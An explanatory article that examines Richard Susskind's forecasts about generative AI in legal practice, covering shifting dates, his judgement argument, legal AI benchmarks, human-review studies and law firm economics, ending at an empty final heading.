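# Richard Susskind on generative AI in legal practice since 2023

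## What did Susskind say about ChatGPT, and when did he expect it to change the law?

Richard Susskind is a British legal scholar who has worked on computers and the law since the early 1980s. He completed a doctorate on AI and law at Balliol College, Oxford, between 1983 and 1986, and has since written eleven books, most of them about how technology will affect lawyers and courts. According to the Oxford Martin School's *Book talk* (2025), they include *The Future of Law* (1996), *Tomorrow's Lawyers* (2013), *The Future of the Professions* (2015, with his son Daniel), *Online Courts and the Future of Justice* (2019) and *How to Think About AI* (2025). From 1998 to 2023 he was technology adviser to six Lord Chief Justices, who head the judiciary of England and Wales, starting with Lord Bingham. In Legal Futures' *Susskind ends time as LCJ's tech adviser as he predicts AI future* (2023), he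 recalled that the judges of 1998 had almost no basic technology, not even computers or email.

Michael Cross, news editor of the Law Society Gazette, reviewed Susskind's forecasts and judged the record "pretty good". In 1998 Susskind had said that within 15 years people would turn first to the internet for information on anything, and they were doing so long before the 15 years were up. But Cross also noted that AI plays only a small part in *The End of Lawyers?* (2008), which is odd for an author with a doctorate in the subject. In *Systems vs. Mindsets*, a June 2025 podcast interview for the American Arbitration Association, Susskind said that nobody in the field in the 1980s or 1990s had conceived of anything as powerful as generative AI, and that it had all come far more quickly than he expected.

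### Decision trees and language models

Susskind began with a much older kind of AI than ChatGPT. In the late 1980s he and Phillip Capper, another legal academic, built an expert system for the Latent Damage Act 1986. In an expert system, people write out the rules of a field as a decision tree that the program follows. The Act deals with defects, such as bad foundations, that come to light years after somebody's negligence. It can give the owner three years from discovery to sue, with a final cut-off fifteen years after the negligent act. The user of a program for such a statute answers questions such as when the damage happened and when the owner could first have known about it, and each answer leads to another question or to a conclusion. Susskind told the American Arbitration Association that the tree had more than two million paths. *AI is about to completely change construction law*,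 by the construction law firm Fenwick Elliott, dates the first use of AI in that field to this system, in 1988.

Generative AI produces text or other content on request, using patterns learned from very large amounts of data rather than legal rules written by people. The language model behind ChatGPT calculates which words are likely to follow the text so far, picks one, adds it and repeats the calculation. That makes it far broader than any expert system, since the same program can draft a lease, summarise a judgment or answer a question about divorce.

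It also explains the best-known fault, false case citations. A false citation, with believable parties, a year and a page number, looks very much like a real one, and nothing in the basic procedure checks whether a court ever decided the case. So the program can produce a falsehood in the same assured prose as a truth. Developers can attach a search engine or a database of cases, which helps, though the model can still misreport what it retrieves. An expert system, by contrast, has no answer outside its rules, and when it gives a bad answer, somebody can trace the error to the faulty rule.

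### The "Six thoughts on AI"

ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022. In the middle of 2023, Susskind published a set of short notes on it, which Alex Aldridge reprinted in full in *Generative AI won't disrupt law until late 2020s and beyond, says Susskind*, an article for the news site Legal Cheek.

Susskind began by calling ChatGPT the most remarkable development he had seen in more than 40 years of AI. But he thought that most short-term claims about its effect on lawyers and courts "hugely overstate its likely impact", and that most long-term claims "hugely understate" it. A maxim usually credited to the American futurist Roy Amara makes much the same point about technology in general. The general version is almost impossible to refute, because a year of little change supports the first half and a year of dramatic change can be read as the second half arriving early. Susskind turned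 it into a forecast by adding dates. He wrote that AI would not transform legal and court services within two years, but would do so "in the late 2020s and beyond". He expected the change to build up from many innovations, with no single Uber, Amazon or eBay of law, and he repeated this at the end of the year in Legal IT Insider's *The market will show no loyalty to the traditional way of working*. He did not specify what would count as a transformation, whether in share of cases, fall in price or number of lawyers.

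In the next note, Susskind explains why complaints about the ChatGPT of 2023 did not impress him. He thought the system was important because of what its successors would become. "We are still at the foothills," he wrote, and in the long run he expected AI to be "unfathomably capable" and to outperform people in many if not most activities. He treated whether anyone should want that as a separate question for the debate on ethics and regulation.

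He then placed ChatGPT in the history of AI in law, which he traces back to about 1960. In his view, generative AI adds to earlier techniques such as expert systems rather than replacing them, and other techniques will follow. His most specific technical prediction was that one of the most interesting breakthroughs for law would be systems that systematically question their users to pin down and classify the problem. The latent damage program had done this for one statute. People in legal trouble seldom know which facts matter, so a chatbot that answers only the question they typed may give a fluent but irrelevant answer. Susskind was in effect hoping for systems that question users as expert systems did, but with the breadth of a language model.

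The fourth note is about the pace of progress and is the only one that contains figures. The last two are about whom the technology is for. Susskind observed that nearly all the commentary on AI and law had been about lawyers and judges, whereas discussion of a new drug does not centre on what it means for doctors. He wanted to hear more about clients and people who cannot get legal help at all.

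He also objected to thinking only in terms of what economists call task substitution, where a machine takes over a task that a person does now and the rest of the service stays the same. He wrote that this is like supposing the future of surgery lies in robot surgeons, when the larger gains will probably come from non-invasive treatment and from preventing illness. His legal equivalents were online dispute resolution in place of physical courts and, further off, fewer disputes.

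This last note helps explain the opening one. Susskind was asking how much AI would speed up existing lawyers in the short term and whether, in the long term, people would still need their services in that form. The second is a much bigger change, and drafting contracts faster does not by itself bring it about, so he was not describing a single trend that starts slowly and then accelerates.

### The 300,000-fold figure

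To show how fast the technology was moving, Susskind cited the American inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil, whom he considers the most prescient futurist. He wrote that the performance of neural networks (the programs, loosely modelled on brain cells, that underlie most current AI) was doubling every 3.5 months, "which will mean a 300,000 fold increase in ...".

The note's figures are inconsistent. Doubling every 3.5 months for six years gives about 20.6 doublings, or roughly a 1.6-million-fold increase, about five times the 300,000-fold increase given in the note. A 300,000-fold increase would take about 18.2 doublings, or a little over five years.

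Both of Kurzweil's numbers match "AI and Compute", an analysis that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published in 2018. They almost certainly originated there, whether or not he took them from it directly. The page, now titled *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, compares the computing power used to train AlexNet, which recognised images, in 2012 and AlphaGo Zero, which played the board game Go, in 2017. The later system took 300,000 times as much. The page now gives a doubling time of 3.4 months, but AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* preserves the original wording, which gives 3.5 months and adds that the increase would have been only twelvefold at the traditional pace for computer chips, one doubling every 18 months. Twelvefold growth at that pace takes about five years and four or five months, so OpenAI's numbers are consistent with each other, over a span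 shorter than six years.

The six-year figure probably came from people writing about the analysis. In *Interpreting AI compute trends* (2018), for instance, Ryan Carey compared the largest experiment "now" with the largest "six years ago", counting up to the month of writing rather than to the date of AlphaGo Zero.

The slip of a few months matters less than what the figure measures. OpenAI was counting computing power, which it described as one input to AI progress and chose largely because it is easy to count. It did say that within many areas more computing power seemed to lead predictably to better performance, but that doesn't mean performance doubles whenever computing power does. It is also hard to know what it would mean for an answer to a legal question to be 300,000 times better.

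In the note, written in 2023, Susskind also describes the growth in the present tense and treats a past trend as a forecast. OpenAI warned that past trends could not show how long the growth would last, and by one estimate it had already stopped. The post *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening* put the growth in the largest training runs between 2018 and 2021 at less than one doubling, whereas a 3.5-month doubling time would have given about ten.

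This figure is best ignored, but Susskind's expectation of "great further advances" does not depend on it. That expectation can also be based on other reasons, including the amount of money going into the field, which he mentions in the same note.

### Why a better machine need not mean a changed profession

Susskind expects the law to change more slowly than the technology, even if AI improves as fast as he thinks it will. He says people who predict that the legal profession has only 18 months left are confusing the advance of a technology with its adoption. He told the American Arbitration Association that advance follows an exponential curve, while adoption is "a far more jagged affair" and harder to predict. In late 2023 he had told Legal IT Insider that the reasons for the delay were cultural, commercial and regulatory, and he expected law firms to use AI over the next few years mainly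 to become more productive and more profitable. Legal Futures reported a warning from Matthew Hill, chief executive of the Legal Services Board, which oversees the regulators of lawyers in England and Wales. At a conference where Susskind also spoke, Hill said the profession's "historic inertia" could lead to change being imposed on it.

Susskind's own writing is an example of the gap. He wrote *How to Think About AI* without any AI, although he has spent his career urging others to use such tools. He told the podcast's hosts that using AI would have felt like cheating, and he called his reasons romantic and irrational. He also said the book would probably have been better if he had asked an AI system to tidy up the whole draft. He saw the likeness to the lawyers he criticises, but thought far more was at stake in a public service such as resolving disputes than in a book.

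The distinction explains why he tells enthusiasts to slow down. He accuses sceptics of "technological myopia", by which he means judging the long-term potential of these systems by their present faults. He says a lawyer choosing a tool for today is right to ask how often it makes mistakes. But he thinks it is myopic to assume the answer will be the same in ten years, because huge investment is going into removing the mistakes and today's systems are, as he puts it, the worst they will ever be.

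This is a sound point about bad inference but a weaker reason for confidence, because investment does not guarantee that a particular fault will go away. Susskind's own career provides an example. Expert systems were once in vogue too, and the Law Society Gazette says he knew their shortcomings well. More work on decision trees did not fix them, and the breakthrough came from a different technique. Susskind's answer is that he expects the same to happen again. The Oxford Martin School summarises his view that technologies not yet invented will affect us more in the 2030s than today's tools will. But his forecast then depends on inventions that nobody can yet inspect, and his dates are harder to defend than the general direction.

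### The dates side by side

Susskind's most recent predicted dates come from his opening essay in a new edition of *The Future of Law*. Neil Rose (2026) quoted the essay at length in *Susskind: Judgement will not save lawyers from march of AI*. The edition, from Oxford University Press, reprints the full 1996 text thirty years after it first appeared. Susskind announced it in Practice Source's *OUP To Republish 30 Yr Ed of Susskind's, THE FUTURE OF LAW*, where he said it adds a chapter-by-chapter commentary and that the opening essay draws together 45 years of his writing. He also noted that only one person in 25 in the United Kingdom was online in 1996. He argued then that technology would transform legal practice and the administration of justice, a thesis he says now looks "rather self-evident and prosaic".

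| When he said it | What he expected | By when |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2023 (Aldridge) | AI transforms legal and court services | Late 2020s "and beyond"; not within two years |
| Autumn 2023 (Legal Futures) | The legal world could be "turned on its head" | 2030; not in the next couple of years |
| Late 2023 (Legal IT Insider) | New competitors to law firms emerge | Towards the end of the decade; not within 18 months |
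| June 2025 (American Arbitration Association) | Generative AI becomes "entirely reliable" | 2030 |
| June 2025 (American Arbitration Association) | Lawyers face real disruption | The 2030s |
| September 2026 (Rose) | Generative AI is reliable for most practical purposes, mostly without human supervision | Early 2030s |

Some of these predictions are compatible even though they seem to disagree. In June 2025 he gave two dates in one conversation, 2030 for reliable systems and the 2030s for disruption. They differ because the technology advances before people adopt it. Similarly, new competitors can start up towards 2030 without changing much by then.

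Susskind's date for the transformation itself, though, has moved. In mid-2023 he expected it to begin in the late 2020s. In June 2025, when asked whether the time had come for lawyers to work out what was next, he answered, "I think that'll be the thirties", and added that the longer-term thinking would not start before then. The first forecast allowed for some delay because it included the words "and beyond". His remarks to Legal IT Insider allowed for less, because he insisted that how people seek legal help would look very different as the decade ended. Slow adoption cannot excuse that forecast if it proves wrong, because it is about what people will be doing.

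He also moved the quiet period back. The two years he allowed for it in mid-2023 had just run out when he told the podcast that people were overstating what would happen in the next two or three. Both times, he put the real change roughly five years ahead. Two forecasts are weak evidence of a pattern, and he may simply have learned something about how slowly law firms move, but a forecast deserves some suspicion when its date keeps moving back.

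His date for reliable systems has moved less, from 2030 to the early 2030s, but he has loosened the standard from "entirely reliable" to reliable "for most practical purposes". The change in wording may not mean much, because one phrase comes from a conversation and the other from a book, where he introduced it with "if pinned down". In the same podcast he had said that AI researchers hold six different hypotheses about where the technology will end up and that nobody can predict the future, so his dates are at most best guesses.

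Susskind's prediction for that date became stronger between 2025 and 2026. In 2023 he predicted that the market for legal help would change. By 2026 he also expected that most of these systems would no longer need a person to check them, and that keeping one "in the loop" would more likely make the results worse. A lawyer's review is the usual safeguard against false statements that sound plausible, and his prediction that it would mostly do harm depends on his view of what a lawyer's judgement is for.

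## Why does he think AI can do lawyers' work without reasoning like a lawyer?

Susskind begins with what the client wants. He told the American Arbitration Association that "people don't want doctors, they want health", and he thinks much the same is true of lawyers. A client wants to settle a dispute, stay out of trouble or know where they stand, and a lawyer's reasoning is one way to achieve that. The value of that reasoning depends on its results, but he thinks lawyers often treat it as valuable in itself.

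*How to Think About AI* distinguishes process-thinkers, who judge a system by how it works, from outcome-thinkers, who judge it by its results. In a review of the book, Cross gives Susskind's examples as the linguist Noam Chomsky for process and the late American diplomat Henry Kissinger for outcomes. A lawyer who dismisses ChatGPT because it only predicts the next word is process-thinking. That description of ChatGPT is accurate, but a client with a lease to sign needs to know whether the lease is good.

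Susskind can therefore agree with sceptics that AI doesn't reason as lawyers do. He said on the podcast that these systems perform well without copying human reasoning because they have their own strengths in data, algorithms and processing power. His definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) doesn't mention reasoning either. In the essay that Rose quotes, he defines it as systems "as apparently capable as humans" at all tasks that need our full range of cognitive skills. A German review of the same book, beck-aktuell's *Rezension "The Future of Law"* (2026), sets a stronger condition, describing AGI as having mental abilities structured like human thought.

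### Automation, innovation and elimination

Susskind distinguishes three uses of technology, and his surgery comparison has an example of each. Automation speeds up existing work, as robotic surgery does. A legal example would be software that drafts the contract a junior lawyer used to draft. Innovation, in his sense, makes possible what was not possible before, as non-invasive therapy does. In law it could mean sound guidance for a tenant who could never have afforded a solicitor. Elimination removes the need for the service, as preventive medicine does. The legal equivalent might be a system that warns two companies that they have read a delivery clause differently, before either has broken it.

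He describes the first 65 years of legal technology as a story of automation. Botsford's *Book review* for Legal Cheek retells his favourite case of elimination, the horse manure that endangered the world's cities in the 1890s. Nobody solved that problem with a better machine for clearing manure, because cars replaced the horses. (Cars brought plenty of problems of their own, and Botsford expects new legal problems to replace any that AI removes.)

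This is also why he distrusts studies that treat AI as a way to replace people task by task. A typical study lists the tasks in a job, estimates which ones a machine could do and adds them up. For litigation, it would count the hours AI saves in preparing cases but miss the disputes that never start.

He is right about what such studies leave out, but the missing effect may not be the larger one. His claim is also harder to check than the estimates he rejects, because nobody can list the tasks of a service that does not exist yet. In *The Future of the Professions*, Susskind and Susskind (2018) expected technology to both help professionals and replace them in the medium term, with replacement dominating in the long run.

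Task substitution can also change the market by itself. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) looks at how companies choose between doing recurring legal work themselves and paying a law firm. AI that helps a company's own lawyers with single tasks makes it cheaper to keep the work in-house, but doing without the law firm also requires reliable execution, checking and professional judgement.

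### Not-us thinking

Susskind has some sympathy for professionals who cannot see past their own methods, since "long years of education, training, and plain hard graft" (quoted in Botsford) tie their status and often their wealth to their craft. This leads to what he calls not-us thinking, the belief that AI will transform other people's professions but not one's own.

Susskind and his son Daniel studied eight professions for their 2015 book and found that members of each saw far more scope for AI in the other seven than in their own, which they said took creativity, empathy or judgement. Cross suggests that a little technical knowledge helps sustain this belief, because a lawyer who has learned to call AI a glorified text-predictor can dismiss it without thinking further.

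The eight professions cannot all be right, but the pattern does not show where they went wrong. Lawyers may underrate what AI can do in law, or they may overrate what it can do in medicine, because they know what is hard about legal work and have never had to examine a patient. Not-us thinking is a good reason to distrust a lawyer's confidence on the subject, but it is weak evidence of what AI can do.

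### The judgement argument

Of the special qualities that lawyers claim, judgement is the one they most often treat as decisive. Susskind answered them in September 2026, in the essay that Rose quotes. Set out in steps, his argument runs:

1. Clients want outcomes, and a lawyer's methods matter only as a means to them.
2. Judgement is one of those methods, a human tool for managing uncertainty.
3. What matters, then, is whether a machine can handle uncertainty well, by whatever means.
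4. Machines can, because they draw on "oceans of data", while humans rely on "modest mini-databases of personal experience".
5. The judgement objection therefore falls away.

Susskind compares asking whether AI can make judgements to asking whether submarines can swim, a comparison that the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra made famous in the 1980s. He says machines can "manifestly and absolutely" handle uncertainty.

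Susskind's reply answers the objection only if a machine can handle uncertainty at least as well as a competent lawyer would, because even a coin toss handles uncertainty in the sense that it produces a decision. He does more to assert that machines can meet this standard than to show it.

### When people are owed a process

The idea that clients want outcomes is most convincing for clients who only want to avoid legal pitfalls. In ABA Journal's *Perplexed about AI?*, Susskind warns lawyers not to overestimate how attached these clients are to a human lawyer if an AI system can do this for them. A company checking 500 supplier contracts probably feels no such attachment.

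Susskind makes a partial exception for criminal law, where he thinks society may regard human involvement as "intrinsically important". Here he concedes more than he seems to intend, because anyone who accepts this has to explain why human involvement doesn't matter in the same way when a court takes a child from a parent or evicts a tenant. He expects even family law to be run "differently, but sensitively", with help from systems that detect and express human-like emotions, but a parent who wanted a person to listen might not accept that as the same thing.

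The comparison with health also fails in a dispute. Doctor and patient both want the patient to get better, whereas two people in court usually want opposite results. The loser's main reason to accept the result is that the procedure was fair. Even outside court, clients often cannot check the outcome for years. Mistakes in a will, for example, may come to light only after the person who signed it has died. Clients therefore have to rely on the lawyer's training and methods as evidence that the work is good. Tests of AI systems could supply better evidence, so the quality of those tests is important to Susskind's case.

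His account of judgement is also too narrow. Judgement does partly involve managing uncertainty, such as estimating how a court will rule. But a lawyer also helps a client decide whether a likely win is worth two years of stress, and a judge has to decide how much notice is "reasonable". More data would help with both decisions, but neither is simply a matter of predicting a fact.

### How well AI does legal work

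Experiments can partly answer whether machines handle legal uncertainty well. LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) describes one that the evaluation company Vals AI published in October 2025. Lawyers and four AI products, including ChatGPT, answered the same 210 legal research questions, and a group of law firms and academics marked the answers blind. The lawyers scored 71% for accuracy, and the AI products scored between 79% and 81%. The lawyers took about 23 minutes per question on average, while the AI products took seconds or minutes.

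The lawyers still did better on six of the 21 question types, particularly those that involved distinguishing similar precedents or reconciling conflicting authorities. The three largest legal research platforms did not take part, so the study may understate what the best products could do at the time.

A study of contract drafting from the previous month had a similar result. According to LawNext's *AI Tools Match or Exceed Human Lawyers in Contract Drafting Benchmark Study* (2025), human lawyers produced a reliable first draft 56.7% of the time. The best lawyer did so 70% of the time, and the best AI tool 73.3%. The study used only 30 drafting tasks, so the best tool beat the best lawyer by one draft.

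*Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen et al., 2026) tested newer models much more strictly. Practising American attorneys wrote 413 research questions around novel facts, each with about nine elements that a correct answer had to contain. The models could search the web and a database of cases, and they passed a question only if the answer had every element and every citation checked out. The best of the 13 models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, passed 42.9% of the questions. It earned 85.4% of the marks when partial credit counted, so most of its answers were nearly right, which in law can be worse than being obviously wrong.

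Scores are rising quickly. On 5 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the leaderboard of Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026) with 55.77%, twelve points above Claude Opus 4.8. More than four in ten of its answers still lacked something essential or included a citation that failed the check. No lawyers were given the same questions under the same rule, so the test cannot show that they would do better. The models did worst on questions that required them to reconcile authorities, where the lawyers of 2025 had done comparatively well. The models passed 20.7% of these questions, against 28.4% overall. By area of law, their pass rate was lowest in family law, at 15.9%.

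Without search tools, Claude Opus 4.8 passed only 8.7% of this test's questions, so its success with them came mostly from finding and reading the law, as a lawyer would, and much less from the "oceans of data" in its training. This undermines Susskind's explanation of how AI can do lawyers' work more than his conclusion that it can.

The more awkward limitation for Susskind is that Drozdov and colleagues chose only questions with objective answers, because nobody can mark other questions in the same way. They therefore left out strategy, negotiation, client counselling and judgement under uncertainty, so the strictest of these tests provides little evidence about the ability in dispute. Researchers could test part of that ability directly by asking lawyers and AI systems to estimate the chance of winning in hundreds of real cases, then comparing the estimates with the results. If the estimates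 are accurate, about 70 of every 100 cases given a 70% chance should succeed. If the AI systems' estimates proved more accurate than the lawyers', Susskind would have good evidence for his most important premise.

### Knowing when to say "I don't know"

Handling uncertainty well also means admitting ignorance. LawNext reports that in the 2025 comparison with lawyers, some AI products responded that they could not find the documents they needed. But AI products also hallucinate, stating false or unsupported things as fact. Drozdov and colleagues cite earlier research in which commercial legal tools did so on 17% to 33% of queries. General-purpose models invented authorities far more often.

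On Legal Research Bench, a system that responds that it cannot answer a question fails it, as does one that guesses wrongly. Drozdov and colleagues leave it to future research to measure whether systems express uncertainty, ask for clarification or refer a question to a person when they should.

A factual recall test, in which a model cannot look anything up, can show how much law the model recalls and whether it gives confident but unfounded answers when it cannot recall the law. But it is a poor guide to how well a system would give legal advice, because a good research tool looks things up. Claude Opus 4.8 passed about five times as many questions with its search tools as without them. A recall test also cannot show whether a system would apply a rule correctly to messy facts or detect that a client has left out a decisive fact.

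### Does a human reviewer make the results worse?

Susskind claims that once systems are reliable, a human in the loop will "more likely diminish than improve performance". Research across many fields gives him some support. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis that updates itself as new experiments appear, combines results from 420 papers. People working with AI did about half a standard deviation better than people alone. But in the experiments that also tested AI alone, the pairs did about a third of a standard deviation worse than whichever of the two did better alone.

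*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises an earlier meta-analysis of 106 experiments that suggests why. Working together improved on the human's results when the human was better than the AI, but adding a human made the results about half a standard deviation worse when the AI was better. Susskind's claim is therefore plausible for any task on which AI has clearly overtaken the reviewer. However, he is talking about the systems he expects by the early 2030s, so his claim is not a reason to stop checking the work of today's systems.

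There is less evidence in law, but one trial compared all three arrangements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) recruited 66 law students to check debt cases in which the defendant had not responded. The students decided whether each case met seven legal requirements, and a random half of the students saw an AI system's recommendations, with links to the evidence. On average across the seven requirements, the students working alone were right about 88% of the time, the AI alone about 93% and the students with AI about 94%. The difference between the last two figures is too small to show whether adding student reviewers to the AI helped or harmed accuracy.

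The AI system ran on GPT-4.1, now an old model, and the reviewers were new to the task. *Judge AI* (2026) warns that it is unclear how well students represent experienced legal decision-makers. The result would support Susskind's prediction more strongly with a better model and less strongly with more experienced reviewers.

The order of the work matters too. Kahn (2025), in *The problem with 'human in the loop' AI?*, describes a study of medical diagnosis in which doctors who gave a second opinion on ChatGPT's diagnosis did better than doctors or ChatGPT alone. When ChatGPT gave the second opinion, the results were worse. Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* reports something similar from a trial with about 100 law students. When they used AI to revise their own memos, weak drafts often improved and strong ones sometimes got worse. Susskind's phrase covers all these arrangements, even though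 their results differ.

A reviewer also cannot catch every error. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, distinguishes errors that appear on the page, such as an invented case, from omissions, such as a controlling decision the system missed. A lawyer can look up an invented case, but can find a missing decision only by redoing the research, because nothing in the document points to it. Williams concludes that courts and bar associations are relying on human review because they lack evidence of how often AI tools fail, how serious the failures are, and how easy they are to detect. Susskind would welcome this criticism of human review, but without that evidence nobody can tell when it is safe to drop the review.

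### The duty a machine cannot inherit

Some critics would keep human lawyers even if AI did the work better. In a 2026 guest post for Legal Futures, *AI can do the work but it cannot inherit the lawyer's duty*, the futurologist Rocky Scopelliti argues that a lawyer owes duties to clients and the court, can explain and defend a decision, and faces discipline for getting it wrong. He says an AI system can do none of this in any meaningful way. An article in the Law Gazette makes a similar point about English practice, where lawyers can delegate work but a named person is still expected to control it and answer for it.

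Botsford reports that Susskind wants a new form of legal personality for AI systems, so that the law can impose duties on them. He could offer this as an answer, but it would be weak on its own, because a program has no career to lose and can't pay compensation unless somebody provides the money.

A better reply would apply outcome-thinking to the lawyer's duty. The client benefits from that duty because it brings careful work, loyalty and compensation when things go wrong. The law could require the company that sells the system to provide all three, and to carry insurance as law firms do. The people who build and test the system would then be accountable, and Susskind expects many lawyers to move into that work. Scopelliti also worries about lawyers who rubber-stamp what AI produces. That worry supports Susskind's position, because a client whose lawyer signs off without doing the reasoning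 has someone to blame but little protection from mistakes.

This reply depends on companies accepting liability that they would probably prefer to disclaim. It also covers only what lawyers owe their clients. An English advocate must tell the court about a binding decision that goes against the client, even if the other side has missed it. That duty protects other people from what the client wants, so giving clients the outcomes they prefer cannot replace it. Somebody would have to build the duty into the machine against the wishes of the people paying for it.

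## What does he tell law firms and law schools to do?

Susskind's advice to law firms starts from the idea that if clients want outcomes rather than lawyers, they will eventually go to whoever supplies those outcomes best. At the end of 2023 he told Legal IT Insider that technology had become a strategic matter for firms' boards for the first time. Until then boards had mostly asked what a new system for running the office would cost, but now managing partners could see that AI would take over some of the work they sold.

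He thought a firm's toughest new competitor would be a client equipped with AI. A company with a small legal department sends contracts to a law firm partly because it lacks the people to handle them. If software does most of the drafting and checking, the department can handle the contracts itself, and the firm loses the work to its client rather than to another firm.

### The innovator's dilemma

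Susskind also warned firms against waiting, saying that "by the time they need to change, it's too late". He called this the innovator's dilemma, a term from the Harvard business scholar Clayton Christensen, who studied why well-run companies lose to newcomers with worse products.

Christensen's best-known case is steel. At first, small mills that melted scrap could make only the cheapest bars, and the big steelmakers were happy to leave them that business because it earned so little. As the small mills improved and moved up to better steel, the big steelmakers gave up their least profitable line at each step, which made sense at the time. Eventually the small mills could make the best products too, at costs the big steelmakers could not match.

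In *The scrambled competitive map*, an essay for Harvard Law School's Center on the Legal Profession, Roberts and Wilkins (2026) describe something like the early stages in law. Demand for the 100 highest-earning American firms grew by less than 2% in late 2025, against nearly 5% for midsize firms, as companies moved routine work to cheaper suppliers or did it themselves. The top firms raised their rates on the work that clients could not move, and their profits per lawyer were nearly 54% higher than in 2019.

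Roberts and Wilkins recall Christensen's observation that margins often peak just before an industry breaks up. That may be happening here, but profits also rise in a business that is simply doing well, so a managing partner cannot tell from record profits which is happening.

Law firms have a further reason to put off spending. Partners usually share the profits each year, so they pay for a new system out of their own incomes, and a partner close to retirement may never see the return. American firms cannot easily raise the money from outside investors, because professional rules in most states allow only lawyers to own law firms.

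Still, "too late" is probably too strong. A law firm that waits can rent much the same software as everyone else, whereas a steelmaker that waited had to build a new mill. Moving early is also risky, since a firm may commit to a tool that the next model makes obsolete. A late firm would find it harder to win back clients who have already learned to do without it than to get the software.

### Compete or build

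By 2025 Susskind was telling lawyers more bluntly that they could either compete with AI systems, believing that lawyers would continue to outperform them, or build the systems. He told the American Arbitration Association that competing was "a daft career plan" and, in the long run, a daft business strategy too. This advice is older than ChatGPT. Rose had already reported that Susskind used a Westminster policy forum to urge lawyers to help build the machines.

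A lawyer who builds systems still supplies legal knowledge, but instead of advising clients one at a time, puts it into a system that many clients can use. In the 2026 essay that Rose quotes, Susskind predicts that the businesses that thrive will be those that build such systems. He thinks clients might still want the finest lawyers in a crisis, but sees little scope for traditional lawyering beyond that.

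Building systems would also change how a firm earns money. A firm that takes ten hours to review a contract at £300 an hour charges £3,000. If AI cuts the work to two hours, the bill falls to £600, and the firm needs five times as many contracts to earn the same amount. If the firm instead puts its knowledge into a system and licenses it to 200 companies for £20,000 a year each, it takes in £4 million a year, and each additional customer adds very little to its costs. But it has to pay for the system before it has any customers, and a rival with an equally good one can charge half the price.

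Some large firms are moving this way. Roberts and Wilkins report that Kirkland & Ellis, the world's highest-grossing law firm, is spending about $500 million on AI it will own, with 180 technologists studying how 250 of its lawyers work. A&O Shearman has made tools that it plans to sell. According to Axios' *AI threatens Big Law's talent pipeline* (2026), firms are racing to put their lawyers' knowledge into client portals and self-service tools.

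However, Kirkland has revenue of $10 billion a year, and very few firms could copy it. A firm that builds still has to compete, but with software companies. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic launched a set of legal tools, Microsoft put a legal agent inside Word, and OpenAI set up a legal division. The engineers behind Microsoft's agent came from Robin AI, a legal technology company that had collapsed a few months earlier. The daft plan and Susskind's alternative, "build", are therefore both risky, and most law firms have less experience of building.

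His advice can't work for everybody either. A system is profitable because a few people can use it to serve thousands of clients, so the profession could follow his advice and still end up much smaller. Susskind accepts that the change may come at the expense of traditional lawyering and says he cares more about law and justice than about preserving an old model of work.

### The charge against elite firms

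Susskind does not think the leading firms are listening. In the same essay he writes that many elite global firms, whatever they say in press releases, privately see AI as a way of "boosting their profits under the old pyramidic structure". In that structure, a small number of partners sit above a large number of juniors. *From up or out to up and out*, from the Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession, describes the base of the pyramid as subsidising the top. The firm bills a junior's hours for much more than the junior costs, and the partners share the difference.

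Outsiders cannot check what partners at these firms say in private, though Susskind has spent years advising the firms. One firm said something similar in public. In 2023 Allen & Overy, now part of A&O Shearman, introduced Harvey, an AI assistant for lawyers, and called it a "gamechanger" that would transform the industry. Yet it told the Financial Times that Harvey would not save the firm or its clients money. When Paul Rogerson of the Law Society Gazette asked how both could be true, the firm replied that Harvey saved its lawyers "an hour here and an hour there", that many factors went into setting fees, and that it was too early to be specific.

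That answer doesn't explain what happens to the hours saved. A firm that bills by the hour loses income when AI saves time, unless its lawyers fill that time with other billable work or it raises its rates. A firm that charges a fixed fee keeps the whole saving. AI can therefore raise profits within the pyramid, but only if prices do not fall as fast as the hours worked.

### What the market did

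Stashenko (2026) reports in *The billable hour is not dead, but AI is chipping away* that about 70% of law firms have adopted AI tools since 2022. American firms' spending on technology rose by 9.7% in 2025, which Thomson Reuters, a seller of legal software, calls the fastest real growth on record. Roberts and Wilkins report that 52% of clients' in-house legal departments use generative AI, up from 23% a year earlier.

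Pricing has hardly changed by comparison. About 90% of what American clients pay law firms is still billed by the hour. The best-known exception is Baker McKenzie, the eighth-largest American firm by revenue, which has begun to charge some clients by the value of the work, according to Speck (2026), *WSJ: Baker McKenzie Looks to Abandon the Billable Hour as Default*. Its global chair, Sunny Mann, told the Wall Street Journal that "the hourly rate isn't the right metric" and that he expected other firms to follow.

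This fits Susskind's charge, though it can also be read as a defeat for the old model. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright said in Bloomberg Government's *AI, Billing Emerge as Crossroads for Texas Law Firms and Clients* (2026) that when AI saves time on an hourly matter, the client pays less. A fee based on value lets the firm keep some or all of that saving. Mann also expects AI to speed up deals and thinks cheaper litigation may create more appetite for it, all of which is automation in Susskind's terms.

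Clients are also putting pressure on law firms. Above the Law (2026) reports that Meta's billing rules now let it refuse to pay for tasks it thinks AI could have done, such as summarising a deposition (a witness's sworn testimony before trial). Zscaler, a security company, will not pay for time spent on work that AI produced.

The best support for Susskind's view of the AI-equipped client as a competitor to law firms comes from a 2025 survey of corporate legal departments by the consultancy Harbor, which Roberts and Wilkins cite. In the survey, 65% of departments had deliberately kept work in-house over the previous two years, and the share expecting to spend more on outside lawyers had fallen from 58% to 37%. But companies have been building up their legal departments since the 1990s, long before they had AI to help, and most have still spent around 60% of their legal budgets outside. Until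 that figure clearly falls, clients are competitors mainly for routine work.

It is not even clear whether AI raises or lowers the hours lawyers bill. According to The Professions Cloud's *Clients Are Doing the AI Math* (2026), the software company Clio reported in October 2026 that AI was raising billed hours, while its competitor Everlaw reported that in-house teams were using AI to cut their use of law firms. Both could be right, since a firm can lose simple work and bill more hours on the rest.

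### Fewer juniors?

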